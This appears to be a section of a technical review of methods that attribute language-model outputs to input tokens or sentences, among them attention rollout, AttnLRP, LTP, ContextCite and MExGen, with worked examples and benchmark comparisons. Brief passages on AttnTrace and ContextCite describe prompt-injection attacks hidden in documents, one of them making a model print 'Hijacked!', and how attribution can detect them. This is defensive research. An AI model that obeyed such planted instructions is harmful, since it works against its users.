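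Few studies seem to have directly repeated the 2019 experiments on such models. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the dispute led researchers to change or remove whole heads instead. Dangal and Shakya (2026) come closer to the original question in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They raised the attention logits of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in GPT-2, OPT 1.3B and two small Llama 3.2 models to test whether more attention to these tokens would help the models use earlier text.

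At the strongest setting, average attention to these words at a distance of five tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the models' use of earlier text did not improve. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed no clear effect, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed some sign of harm, and OPT's gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words contribute through the information in their hidden states, not through the attention they receive.

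That conclusion is too strong. A hidden state can influence other positions only if some head attends to it, so hidden states and attention can't be alternatives. The experiment also applied the same change to every head, which could help some and harm others. It used only two random seeds for each of the two Llama models, and Dangal and Shakya did not check the change in attention at the longer distances where they found no effect. They do show that a moderate, verified increase in attention need not change a model's behaviour in the expected direction. They did not test whether an attention heatmap can explain a single prediction.

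*AttnTrace* (2025), a paper on finding the passage in a long prompt that caused a particular output, reports problems that bear more directly on heatmaps. Attention averaged over heads was noisy and concentrated on delimiters such as full stops. It also spread across passages when several could each have caused the output. If a prompt contains two separate malicious instructions to print "Hijacked!", each can receive less attention than it would alone, which makes both harder to find. Removing one passage at a time has a similar weakness, because the remaining instruction can still produce the output.

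Comparisons on current models also depend on the measure. Huang and Chan compare last-layer attention with other methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They warn that a method can do better on Soft-NC, the test on which HETA had its largest lead, simply because its attribution scores are higher on average. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead fits attention weights to the measured effects of removing parts of the input.

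## Attention rollout and relevance propagation: following a prediction through every layer

The last layer's attention weights show only which positions that layer reads from. In Llama 3.1 8B, 31 earlier layers have already moved information between positions. When the model completes "The key to the cabinets", a head in the last layer may put most of its weight on the position of "cabinets". If an earlier layer copied the grammatical number of "key" to that position, the head could be reading that "key" is singular. A heatmap would still colour "cabinets" and suggest that the model had used the wrong noun.

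In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured how badly this mixing affects attention weights. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, using texts like the one about the key. They then replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and recorded the effect on the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between attention weights and these effects was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.20 in layers two to five, and 0.29 in the last layer. Above the third layer, the weights were almost uniform.

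### Multiplying attention weights across layers

Abnar and Zuidema's remedy, attention rollout, estimates how much of each input token has reached a position by a given depth. For each layer, rollout averages the attention weights over the heads, which gives a matrix W with one row per position. It then mixes W equally with the identity matrix I, in which every position has a weight of 1 on itself. Finally, it multiplies the result by the rollout of the layers below:

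R₁ = ½(W₁ + I)

Rₗ = ½(Wₗ + I) · Rₗ₋₁

The identity matrix stands for the old vector that the residual stream carries forward. Using a factor of ½ means assuming that this vector and the attention block's output always matter equally. Each row of R adds up to 1 and gives the share that each input token contributes to one position.

In the last layer of the small transformer, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effects of replacing words, compared with 0.29 for the raw weights. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model that Abnar and Zuidema used to classify film reviews, the correlation with gradient scores rose only from 0.09 for the raw weights to 0.13 for rollout.

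Both of these models are bidirectional. Rollout has a more serious problem in a left-to-right model, as a two-token text shows. The first token can attend only to itself. Suppose that in every layer the second token puts 0.6 of its attention weight on the first token and 0.4 on itself. Averaging with the identity matrix changes these weights to 0.3 and 0.7. The second position's rollout score for its own token is therefore 0.7 after one layer and 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 after two, and it keeps shrinking with each layer as the first token's score grows.

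| Layers | Share of the first token | Share of the second token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 0.99999 | 0.00001 |

The first token ends up with nearly everything because its position never takes in anything from later tokens. Every layer mixes more of the first token into the second position, where the second token's share shrinks by 30% per layer. This would happen even if the second token attended only weakly to the first. With an attention weight of 0.1, the first token's share at the second position would still reach 81% after 32 layers.

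Attention sinks make the problem worse. If every later token gave 80% of its attention to the start marker in every layer, the other tokens' combined share would be less than one ten-millionth after 32 layers. Abnar and Zuidema warned that their methods would favour the first tokens in left-to-right models, and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

They also proposed attention flow, which treats the mixed weights as pipes with limited capacity. For each input token separately, it computes the largest amount that could flow between that token and the position of interest. In the two-token text, the second token's own route has a capacity of 0.7 in every layer, so its score stays at 0.7 at any depth. The first token's score reaches 1 after four layers and stays there. Attention flow takes far longer to compute than rollout. Doubling the length of the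 text multiplies the computing time by up to 16, compared with 4 for rollout. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) consider attention flow infeasible for large models.

### Why rollout loses detail with depth

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed how the rows of the rollout matrix become more alike with depth. They used the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two most different rows. It is 1 when two rows share no token with nonzero weight and 0 when all rows are identical. In the two-token text, the rows after one layer are (1, 0) and (0.3, 0.7), so the coefficient is 0.7. After 32 layers it is about 0.00001.

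Their experiments used transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. The coefficient was 0.17 in models with three layers and 0.0000015 in models with twenty, so in the deepest models rollout gave every position practically the same score. Rollout lost this detail even though the deep models predicted age about as well as the shallow ones.

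Identical rows may favour one token or spread the scores evenly. In the age models, where all tokens can attend to each other, the shared scores were fairly even. In a left-to-right model, the scores at every position gradually concentrate on the first token, so the rows converge. The mathematics applies to any rollout matrix, but the measured coefficients come from small models of tabular data and may not carry over to language models.

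Biccari and colleagues don't regard rollout as a faithful attribution method. Its ranking of all 72 measurements was almost uncorrelated with approximate SHAP scores, although the two methods shared on average at least half of their top six.

Rollout also has problems unrelated to depth. It ignores the value vectors, so token A in the three-token head counts for 0.7 even though it adds almost nothing to the output. It also ignores the feedforward blocks. Finally, its scores don't depend on the target, so the input tokens get the same scores whether the target is "is" or "are". Deiseroth and colleagues blame this last problem in particular for rollout's tendency to highlight irrelevant tokens.

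One of Abnar and Zuidema's examples shows the effect of computing rollout without a target output. Their model correctly predicted a singular verb for a phrase about an "article" on large "systems", and changing "article" to "articles" reversed the prediction. Rollout gave both nouns fairly high scores, but it couldn't show that "article" supported the singular verb while "systems" probably counted against it, if it had any effect.

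### Splitting the logit among the input tokens

Other methods use the fact that the logit is a sum of what the model's blocks add to it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such method, ALTI-Logit. It first splits each attention block's addition by position, multiplying attention weight by push as in the three-token head. It then estimates which input tokens contributed to the representation at each of those positions.

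In one example, the model predicts "time", and the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to its logit in one layer. The input token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6 from that layer. The token's score is the sum of these amounts over all layers. Unlike rollout, the method depends on the target and gives signed scores. But it doesn't credit any input token with what the feedforward blocks add to the logit, so part of the logit remains unexplained.

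Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on grammatical sentence pairs like those of Yin and Neubig. On average, it ranked the deciding word higher than gradient and removal methods did, and it did especially well when that word was far from the verb. They also tested whether splitting the logit layer by layer in this way could match German and English words in translation models. The error rate was 26.0% in a German-English model, compared with 48.6% for raw attention weights, and 27.3% in a multilingual model, compared with 96.4%. Like Yin and Neubig's test, these tests measure plausibility more directly than faithfulness. Ferrando and colleagues recommend using the method alongside others for debugging, not as a definitive explanation.

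ALTI-Logit estimates how much of each token a vector contains from distances between vectors. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the same measure to trace the most important connections back from the final vector. If a vector y is the sum of several parts z, each part gets

closeness = max(|y| − |z − y|, 0)

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Dividing each part's closeness by the total gives its importance. For example, (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), which get importances of 0.75 and 0.25. But (3, 1) is also the sum of (4, 1) and (−1, 0). In that case the second part gets 0, because it points away from the sum, even though it changed the result.

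The program keeps only connections above a chosen threshold and repeats the process at the next layer down. It took 5 seconds to analyse 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for a method that changes parts of the model and measures the effect. But the importance of a connection depends on the whole vector rather than on any candidate token's logit. The method is mainly meant to find which parts of a model are active, and ranking input tokens is a secondary use.

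### Carrying every token's share forward

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces a prediction through the feedforward blocks as well as the attention blocks. It splits the vector at each position into one component per input token and passes all the components through the model together. At the start, each position's vector comes entirely from its own token. The attention blocks then mix the components across positions using the original attention weights. At the end, each token's score is the dot product of its component with the target's unembedding vector, and the scores add up exactly to the target's logit. When the model predicted "Germany" after "capital of" in a sentence about an artist living in Berlin, "capital" scored 5.27 and "Berlin" 3.48.

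A feedforward block is harder to split because its neurons respond nonlinearly to the whole vector. DePass divides each neuron's actual output among the components using a softmax over their inputs to that neuron. Suppose a neuron receives an input of 2 from "Berlin" and 0 from each of 99 other tokens. The softmax assigns "Berlin" only 7% of the neuron's output and spreads the other 93% over the tokens whose input was 0. The scores still add up to the logit, but as with Integrated Gradients, that doesn't guarantee they are divided sensibly among the tokens.

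Hong and colleagues also tested whether DePass could find misleading words in a prompt. Llama 3.1 8B completed 61% of factual statements correctly, but only 3% when the prompt also contained false information. The researchers used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to an internal direction associated with untruth, and masked them. Accuracy rose to 59%, compared with 16% when an earlier method chose the same number of tokens to mask. However, the earlier method did better on multiple-choice questions with two Qwen2 models. The DePass scores explained an internal direction, not an output token, but the masking test checked them against the model's behaviour.

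ALTI-Logit and DePass both hold the attention weights fixed, so they measure what each token adds through the heads but not its effect on those weights.

### The conservation rule

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backward from the output. It starts with the target's logit, calls this amount relevance, and divides it among the units in the layer below. It repeats this until the relevance reaches the input tokens. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same in every layer:

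Σᵢ Rᵢ (lower layer) = Σⱼ Rⱼ (upper layer)

This resembles completeness in Integrated Gradients, but applies at every step instead of only to the final scores. For a unit that adds up weighted inputs, LRP divides the unit's relevance among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a unit computes 2 × 3 + (−1) × 2 = 4 and has a relevance of 8, the first input gets 12 and the second −4. A function with a single input and output, such as a neuron's activation function, passes its relevance back to its input unchanged.

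These rules work well for simple networks, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weight and the value vector. The conservation rule doesn't determine how to divide relevance between them. The softmax is also difficult to handle because, when its N inputs are all zero, it gives each token a weight of 1/N instead of 0, so part of its output doesn't come from any particular input.

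Early versions of LRP for transformers avoided some of these problems by leaving out parts of the model. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), these versions did not propagate relevance through the feedforward blocks. A 2022 version by Ali and others treated the attention weights as constants, which sends all of a head's relevance through the value vectors. In the three-token head, this gives the same contributions as in the first section, which were 0.07, 0.60 and −0.10.

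### How AttnLRP divides attention

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (*AttnLRP*, 2024) instead send relevance through the attention weights as well. Their rule for a product gives half of its relevance to each factor. They justify the equal split by noting that the product is zero if either factor is zero. Token B's contribution of 0.60 therefore becomes 0.30 for its attention weight and 0.30 for its value vector.

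The relevance of the weights then has to pass through the softmax. With sᵢ for a token's attention logit and aᵢ for its attention weight, the rule is

R(sᵢ) = sᵢ × (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ R(aⱼ))

The three weights have relevances of 0.035, 0.30 and −0.05, which add up to 0.285. For A, the rule gives 1.95 × (0.035 − 0.7 × 0.285), or −0.32. The result is negative because attention to A takes weight away from B. For B the rule gives 0.17, and for C it gives 0 because C's attention logit is 0.

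Each attention logit is a product of a query and a key, so the product rule applies again. The key's half of the relevance goes to the token that received the attention, and the query's half goes to the current position.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the value vector | 0.035 | 0.300 | −0.050 |
| Through the key | −0.160 | 0.084 | 0 |
| Total | −0.125 | 0.384 | −0.050 |

A now has a negative score, which agrees with the effect of deleting it. But the three totals add up to only 0.209, and the current position receives −0.076 through the query. The head's output is 0.57, and the remaining 0.437 goes to a bias term in the softmax, which represents the part of the softmax's output that no input explains. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as preserved because the calculation includes it, but it doesn't appear in the heatmap. They found that earlier rules that assigned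 all of it to the inputs could be numerically unstable.

The softmax rule's relevance scores also change when the same constant is added to every attention logit, although this leaves the attention weights unchanged and has no effect on the head. Adding 1 to all three logits changes A's relevance through the key from −0.160 to −0.242, and C's from 0 to −0.039. The rule is therefore a reasonable approximation, not the only correct way to divide the output. *Revisiting LRP* also argues that LRP methods for transformers violate conservation because they have ignored the encoding of token positions.

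Achtibat and colleagues removed tokens from Wikipedia texts, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. They scored each method by the difference between the two orders' effects on Llama 2 7B, with higher scores being better. AttnLRP scored 10.93, compared with 7.85 for the version with constant attention weights, 4.05 for Integrated Gradients and −0.07 for random scores. Rollout scored −3.49, so its ranking was worse than random. A variant that weights rollout by gradients scored 9.79, which suggests that much of rollout's weakness comes from ignoring the target.

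The difference between the two LRP versions was larger on Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. When Mixtral answered questions about a passage, the token AttnLRP scored highest was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for the earlier version. This second test also measures plausibility.

### A comparison on Llama 3.1 8B

More recently, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested their own method, LTP, in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. LTP starts with the target's unembedding vector and passes it backward through the model, adjusting it at each layer. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding and the vector that arrives at its position. LTP uses AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax and, like AttnLRP, sends half of the signal in an attention head through the value vectors and the other half through the queries and keys.

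The researchers tested each attribution method on short factual statements to complete (Known 1000), questions about a passage (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb). They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how much of the correct token's probability remained. They also did the reverse, keeping only the highest-scoring tokens. If the scores are good, little probability should remain in the first test and a lot in the second. The table shows the second result minus the first, averaged over different numbers of tokens, for Llama 3.1 8B.

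| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, mean | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| DePass | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

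LTP did best on all three datasets, but averaged attention weights came within 2.4 points of it on SQuAD and beat rollout, Integrated Gradients and DePass on every dataset. The experimental design probably helped the attention weights. The researchers removed tokens only from the passage or review on SQuAD and IMDb, and excluded special tokens on Known 1000, so the start marker, where attention sinks usually form, couldn't rank first. Answering a SQuAD question also often means copying words from the passage, and attention heads must attend to a word's position to copy it.

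Rollout did worse than both simpler uses of attention throughout, and on Known 1000 it did worse than a random order. Following attention through every layer made the scores less faithful by this measure, as one would expect from the two-token text.

The film reviews were a difficult test for every method. When the researchers removed review tokens in random order, the model kept about 84% of its original probability on average, so a good ranking was harder to distinguish from a random one. LTP lowered this average to 69%, while no other method brought it below 79%.

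LTP's lead was not consistent across models. On film reviews with Llama 2 7B, averaged attention scored 31.85 and LTP 26.32. On Known 1000 with Qwen3 4B, DePass scored 20.50 and LTP 15.83. The comparison also omits AttnLRP, the method most similar to LTP, so the results don't establish whether LTP improves on AttnLRP. The tests set embeddings to zero, and deleting the tokens instead might change the ranking.

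Jantsch and colleagues also tested whether relevance should pass through the attention weights at all. On the film reviews, they varied the share that LTP sends through the value vectors and kept its other settings the same. The score was 28.37 when everything went through the value vectors, which amounts to holding the attention weights fixed. It rose to 38.26 with an even split and fell to 6.78 when nothing went through the value vectors. Including a token's effect on attention clearly helped in this experiment, but the scores are not directly comparable with those in the main comparison, where the same even split scored 30.17.

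### What the methods cost

Rollout adds only matrix multiplications to the model's forward pass. LTP needs one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass when it recomputes some values to save memory. Both take far less compute than Integrated Gradients, which needs many steps. On long texts, they also take far less than removing tokens one at a time, which needs a forward pass for each token.

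DePass uses no backward pass, but it must keep a separate component for every input token at every position. Hong and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal because the components can be processed in parallel, but Jantsch and colleagues measured a large overhead on long texts with Llama 3.1 8B. On Known 1000, DePass took 15 seconds and LTP took 5. On the longer SQuAD passages, DePass took 5,452 seconds and LTP took 129, with about the same peak memory for both.

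## ContextCite: scoring sentences by removing them

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for explaining answers that a model gives from a supplied document. The method repeatedly deletes random selections of sentences and measures how likely the model's original answer remains each time. It then uses these measurements to calculate a score for every sentence. Propagation methods such as LTP instead analyse a single run on the intact input. The researchers call each scored part of the document a source. They mostly use sentences as sources, but a source can also be a word, a paragraph or a whole document.

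### From deletions to scores

In one example, Llama 3 8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. There are about 3 × 10²⁹ ways to keep some of these sentences and delete the rest, and ContextCite tries only 32 of them. Each time, it keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability, so about half the text remains. Given the shortened text and the question, the model computes the probability p of its original answer, without generating a new one.

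A probability can't go below 0 or above 1, but a sum of scores can. ContextCite therefore converts p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. It then fits a linear model to the 32 results:

predicted value = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₉₈v₉₈

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score, and b is the predicted value for an empty document. This model is called a linear surrogate because it stands in for the language model, but only for this one answer.

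With 99 unknown numbers and 32 measurements, infinitely many linear models would fit perfectly. ContextCite chooses among them with LASSO, a form of regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. In the Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone, so a linear model fitted well.

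The method needs few runs only if few sentences matter. According to a known result on sparse regression, the required number of runs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences but only with the logarithm of the total. Going from 100 sentences to 1,000 would raise it by about half if the number of relevant sentences stayed the same. To check that few sentences matter, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted each sentence on its own and counted those whose absence at least doubled or halved the probability of a statement. There were usually few, both in news summaries and in answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. But this test can miss a sentence that matters if the document repeats its information elsewhere.

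### Two sentences that give the same answer

Suppose a document has three sentences, A, B and C. A and B each state the answer, and C is irrelevant. The output is 1 if A or B is present and 0 otherwise.

Leave-one-out, the simplest removal method, deletes each sentence in turn and uses the drop in the output as its score. A and B both contain the answer, so the model can still read it in one when the other is deleted. All three sentences therefore score 0, as if the model had not used the document.

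Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this. Like the Shapley–Shubik method, they average each sentence's effect over every order in which the sentences can be added. A raises the output from 0 to 1 when it comes before B, which happens in half of the orders, and otherwise changes nothing. A and B therefore score ½ each and C scores 0. The drawback is that an exact calculation requires computing the output for every possible selection of sentences.

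Fitting a linear model to all eight selections, without the LASSO penalty, gives the same scores. The output is always 1 when A is present and averages ½ when A is absent, because B is present in half of those selections. A's score is the difference, ½, and B's score is ½ for the same reason.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Linear fit | ½ | ½ | 0 |

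The scores are reasonable, but the linear model's predictions are wrong for every selection. It predicts 0.25 (its constant b) when A and B are both missing, 0.75 when one of them is present, and 1.25 when both are, whereas the true outputs are 0, 1 and 1. A user who relied on it would expect the output to fall by ½ after deleting A from the full document, but the output would stay at 1.

ContextCite's conversion prevents impossible probabilities like 1.25 but doesn't fix the underlying error. If the answer's probability is 0.98 when A, B or both are present and 0.02 when neither is, the fit predicts 0.997 with both, 0.875 with only one and 0.125 with neither.

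More repetition makes the problem worse, and Shapley values and the linear fit no longer agree. If n sentences each state the answer, each has a Shapley value of 1/n but a weight of only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ in the linear fit. With five such sentences, the scores are 0.2 and about 0.06. The LASSO penalty shrinks small weights further and may set them to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also expect the linear model to fail when many sentences contain the same information. They suggest holding back a few of the deletions when fitting the model, then checking whether it predicts their effects.

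### Two ways to judge the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures of how well scores reflect the effects of deletion. The top-k log-probability drop tests only the highest scores:

top-k drop = log p(answer | full document) − log p(answer | document without the k highest-scoring sources)

A larger drop means the method found sources that mattered more. In the example with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the drop is 0 for k = 1, because either A or B remains, and 3.9 for k = 2. A low drop for a single source can therefore come from repetition in the document rather than bad scores.

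The linear datamodeling score tests all the scores together. For each new random selection of sources, it adds up the scores of the selected sources to predict their combined effect. It then computes the rank correlation between these predictions and the answer's actual probabilities. In the example with three sentences, the scores of ½, ½ and 0 have a rank correlation of 0.82 over all eight selections, even though the linear model gets none of the outputs exactly right. Only the order of the predictions matters, so a constant error doesn't affect the result. Leave-one-out predicts 0 for every selection, so its rank correlation is undefined.

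This second measure favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to random deletions of this kind. The test is fair if the user wants to know what deleting sentences would do, but it doesn't show that ContextCite would do best by another standard, such as replacing sentences with different ones.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about entire Wikipedia articles, HotpotQA has questions that require combining several short documents, and CNN/DailyMail has news articles to summarise. Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored the sources separately for each sentence in the answers from Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini.

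With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradient norm, averaged attention weights and semantic similarity. Using more runs, up to 256, improved its results further. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a user would have to check how well it works on their model before relying on it. ContextCite also did better in tests on Mistral 7B and in a smaller set of tests on Llama 3 70B.

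How many runs ContextCite saves over leave-one-out depends on the document's length. The TyDi QA articles average 166 sentences, so leave-one-out needs about five times as many runs as ContextCite. The news articles average 32 sentences, so the two methods need the same number of runs. For k = 1, no method can have a larger top-k drop than leave-one-out, because leave-one-out measures the effect of removing each sentence on its own.

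According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 runs take 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. The runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses attention weights to predict the effects of removing sentences, which takes less compute.

Two older methods, LIME and Kernel SHAP, also fit a linear model to random deletions, but weight them unequally. LIME gives more weight to deletions that leave the input close to the original. Kernel SHAP chooses weights that make the results Shapley values, so it gives the most weight to deletions that keep almost everything or almost nothing. With 98 sentences, the deletions that keep one sentence have a combined weight of 1, while those that keep 49 have a combined weight of 0.04. ContextCite weights all deletions equally. Its top-k drops were consistently larger than Kernel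 SHAP's, especially with few runs.

When the sources were single words, ContextCite matched or beat the other methods on DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than for sentences. An answer may depend on many words, and words depend on one another more than sentences do, so a sparse sum of separate effects describes their influence less accurately.

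### The text that influenced an answer and the text that supports it

A high ContextCite score means that a sentence made the answer more likely, not that it supports the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the term "contributive attribution" for influence on the answer and "corroborative attribution" for evidence that supports it. Citations that a chatbot writes after its own statements are usually corroborative, and people judge them by whether the cited text backs up the statement.

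ContextCite and a search for supporting text differ most clearly when a model misreads its document. If an article says that a company lost £5 million and the model reports a profit of £5 million, the sentence about the loss should have a high ContextCite score. A search for supporting text would find nothing, so it wouldn't show the user where the error came from.

Supporting text can also have a low score. When Llama 3 8B answered from a long article that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party, the highest-scoring sentence had a score of only 0.039, which corresponds to a 4% change in the odds of the answer. For a sentence in a news summary, the highest score was 34.3. The model may have learned Askin's party in training, or the article may mention it so often that random deletions rarely remove every mention. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations,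 but running the model without the article would help, because the answer should still be likely if the model learned it in training.

The document can also influence a statement indirectly, through words the model has already written. Suppose the document gives a birth year and the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite holds the first sentence fixed when it scores the second. The document may then get no credit for the age, because the age follows from the birth year the model has just written. The same problem arises with "Le chien est noir".

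Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined influence and support to check answers. They gave Llama 3 8B only the sources with the highest scores and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, this separated correct from incorrect answers much better than the same check with the entire document. The model's answers also improved when it answered again using only the top sources. This pruning can help when irrelevant text distracted the model from the right sentences, but not when the model used the wrong sentences.

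ContextCite can also find malicious instructions hidden in a document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues state that the instruction was the top-scoring source more than 95% of the time, but their detailed results show a rate that high for only one of three types of attack. The rate was 90% for 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, 85% for 22 attacks optimised by a program, and 99% (90 of 91) for the third type, on Llama 3 8B.

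One apparent failure of ContextCite shows why influence is the right standard for this task. An article about the town of Tupper Lake contained an attack optimised to cause a refusal, and Phi-3-mini refused to summarise it. But ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a war protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused to discuss this topic without the attack, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

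### Long documents and models that return only text

ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, which many commercial models don't provide. It also scores sources of one fixed size. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces MExGen, which addresses both problems.

When the model returns only text, MExGen has it write a new answer after each deletion and measures how similar that answer is to the original. For example, if the model answers "Not in the context" after the sentence about Beyoncé's birthplace is removed, the similarity is close to zero and the sentence gets a high score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare several similarity measures, including one that compares the meanings of whole answers and BERTScore, which matches their words using BERT's representations.

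These measures only partly replace probabilities. On news summaries by DistilBART, a small summarisation model, scores based on BERTScore had a rank correlation of 0.58 with scores based on log-probability. On questions about Wikipedia passages with Flan-T5-Large, the correlation was 0.47 with one version of MExGen and 0.39 with another. The researchers recommend using log-probabilities where available.

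For long documents, MExGen first scores whole sentences and then divides only the most important ones into phrases or words. With leave-one-out, scoring every word of an article with 40 sentences of 20 words each would take 800 runs. Scoring the sentences takes 40 runs, and dividing the top three into words leaves 37 sentences and 60 words to score, which takes 97 more runs, for a total of 137. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses MExGen this way on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but divides only the top sentence.

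At the finer level, MExGen can use leave-one-out or methods adapted from LIME and SHAP. C-LIME fits a linear model but deletes at most three units at a time. L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by deleting a unit and a few of its neighbours. For larger models, however, Monteiro Paes and colleagues used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to divide. If the answer appears in two sentences of a document, both could score zero at this first stage, and MExGen might then never score their individual words.

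Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the average change in the output as they deleted the highest-scoring units, up to 20% of the text. MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, a version of SHAP for long texts, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. On Wikipedia questions with Llama 3 8B, L-SHAP scored 57.0, leave-one-out 54.9 and PartitionSHAP 38.5. Since the simpler leave-one-out method also beat PartitionSHAP on seven of the eight, most of the advantage probably came from dividing the text sensibly rather than from more elaborate scoring.

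MExGen also did better than asking models to rank the parts of an article by how much they mattered to their summaries. With Granite 3.3 8B, C-LIME scored 18.9 using log-probabilities on one news dataset, compared with 9.5 for the model's own ranking. The gap was smaller for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model for which only text comparison was available. C-LIME scored 12.7 against 10.5 on that dataset and 14.1 against 13.5 on another.

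In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners compared heatmaps for news summaries. They preferred explanations based on BERTScore 57% of the time and those based on log-probability 35% of the time. They also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had done about equally well in the automated tests. Participants were judging plausibility, because they could see the article and the summary but not what the model had depended on. BERTScore compares wording, so scores based on it may highlight phrases that look more like the summary.

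### TokenShapley: scoring words without rerunning the model

A single sentence can contain a name, a date and a number, and a user may want to know the source of only one of them. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) computes Shapley values for individual tokens. Computing them exactly by deletion would require running the model on every possible subset of tokens, which is impossible for any realistic document.

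TokenShapley replaces the language model with a much simpler predictor. For each token in the document, it stores the token and a vector that represents the words before it. To explain a generated token, it computes the same kind of vector for the text leading up to that token, finds the closest stored vectors, and takes a vote among their tokens, giving more weight to closer ones. A document token's score is its Shapley value in this vote. Because the vote has a simple structure, TokenShapley can compute exact values in time proportional to the square of the number of tokens.

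Xiao and colleagues report token-level accuracy 11 to 23% higher than the best earlier methods on two datasets. But under the voting rule, only a document token identical to the generated one can turn a losing vote into a winning one, so only identical tokens can have positive scores. In the translation example, "black" could never have a positive score for "noir". The scores also describe the vote, and the language model could have used the document differently. TokenShapley is therefore better for finding where a copied name or number appears in a document than for showing what influenced the model.

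### Closed models with random output

Many models draw their answers at random, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. If a user changes one word and gets a different answer, the changed word may not be the cause. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, account for this with distribution-based sensitivity analysis, which needs only the text of the answers.

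The method samples many answers to the original prompt. It then swaps one token for another with a similar embedding and samples many answers to the new prompt. A second model turns the answers into vectors, so that different wordings of the same advice count as similar. If the original answers are as similar to the new ones as to one another, the swap made no detectable difference. The token's score is the size of the difference, averaged over several replacement tokens. A statistical test checks whether chance could explain the difference.

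With 100 tokens, five replacements for each token and 20 answers per prompt, a single heatmap requires more than 10,000 answers.

Rauba and colleagues compared the token rankings of seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, and the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was 0.14. The researchers conclude that the models are sensitive to different words, but chance is another possible reason for the low correlations. In their clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, so the order of such words may be mostly noise. The correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also fluctuated when the researchers drew few answers.

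Replacing a word with a similar one also tests something different from deleting it. Changing "eggs" to "egg" in the restaurant prompt would probably leave the recommendation unchanged, even if the model relied on the fact that the diner can't eat eggs. A low score from such a swap means that the exact word made little difference, but the model may still have needed its meaning.

### Text with pieces missing

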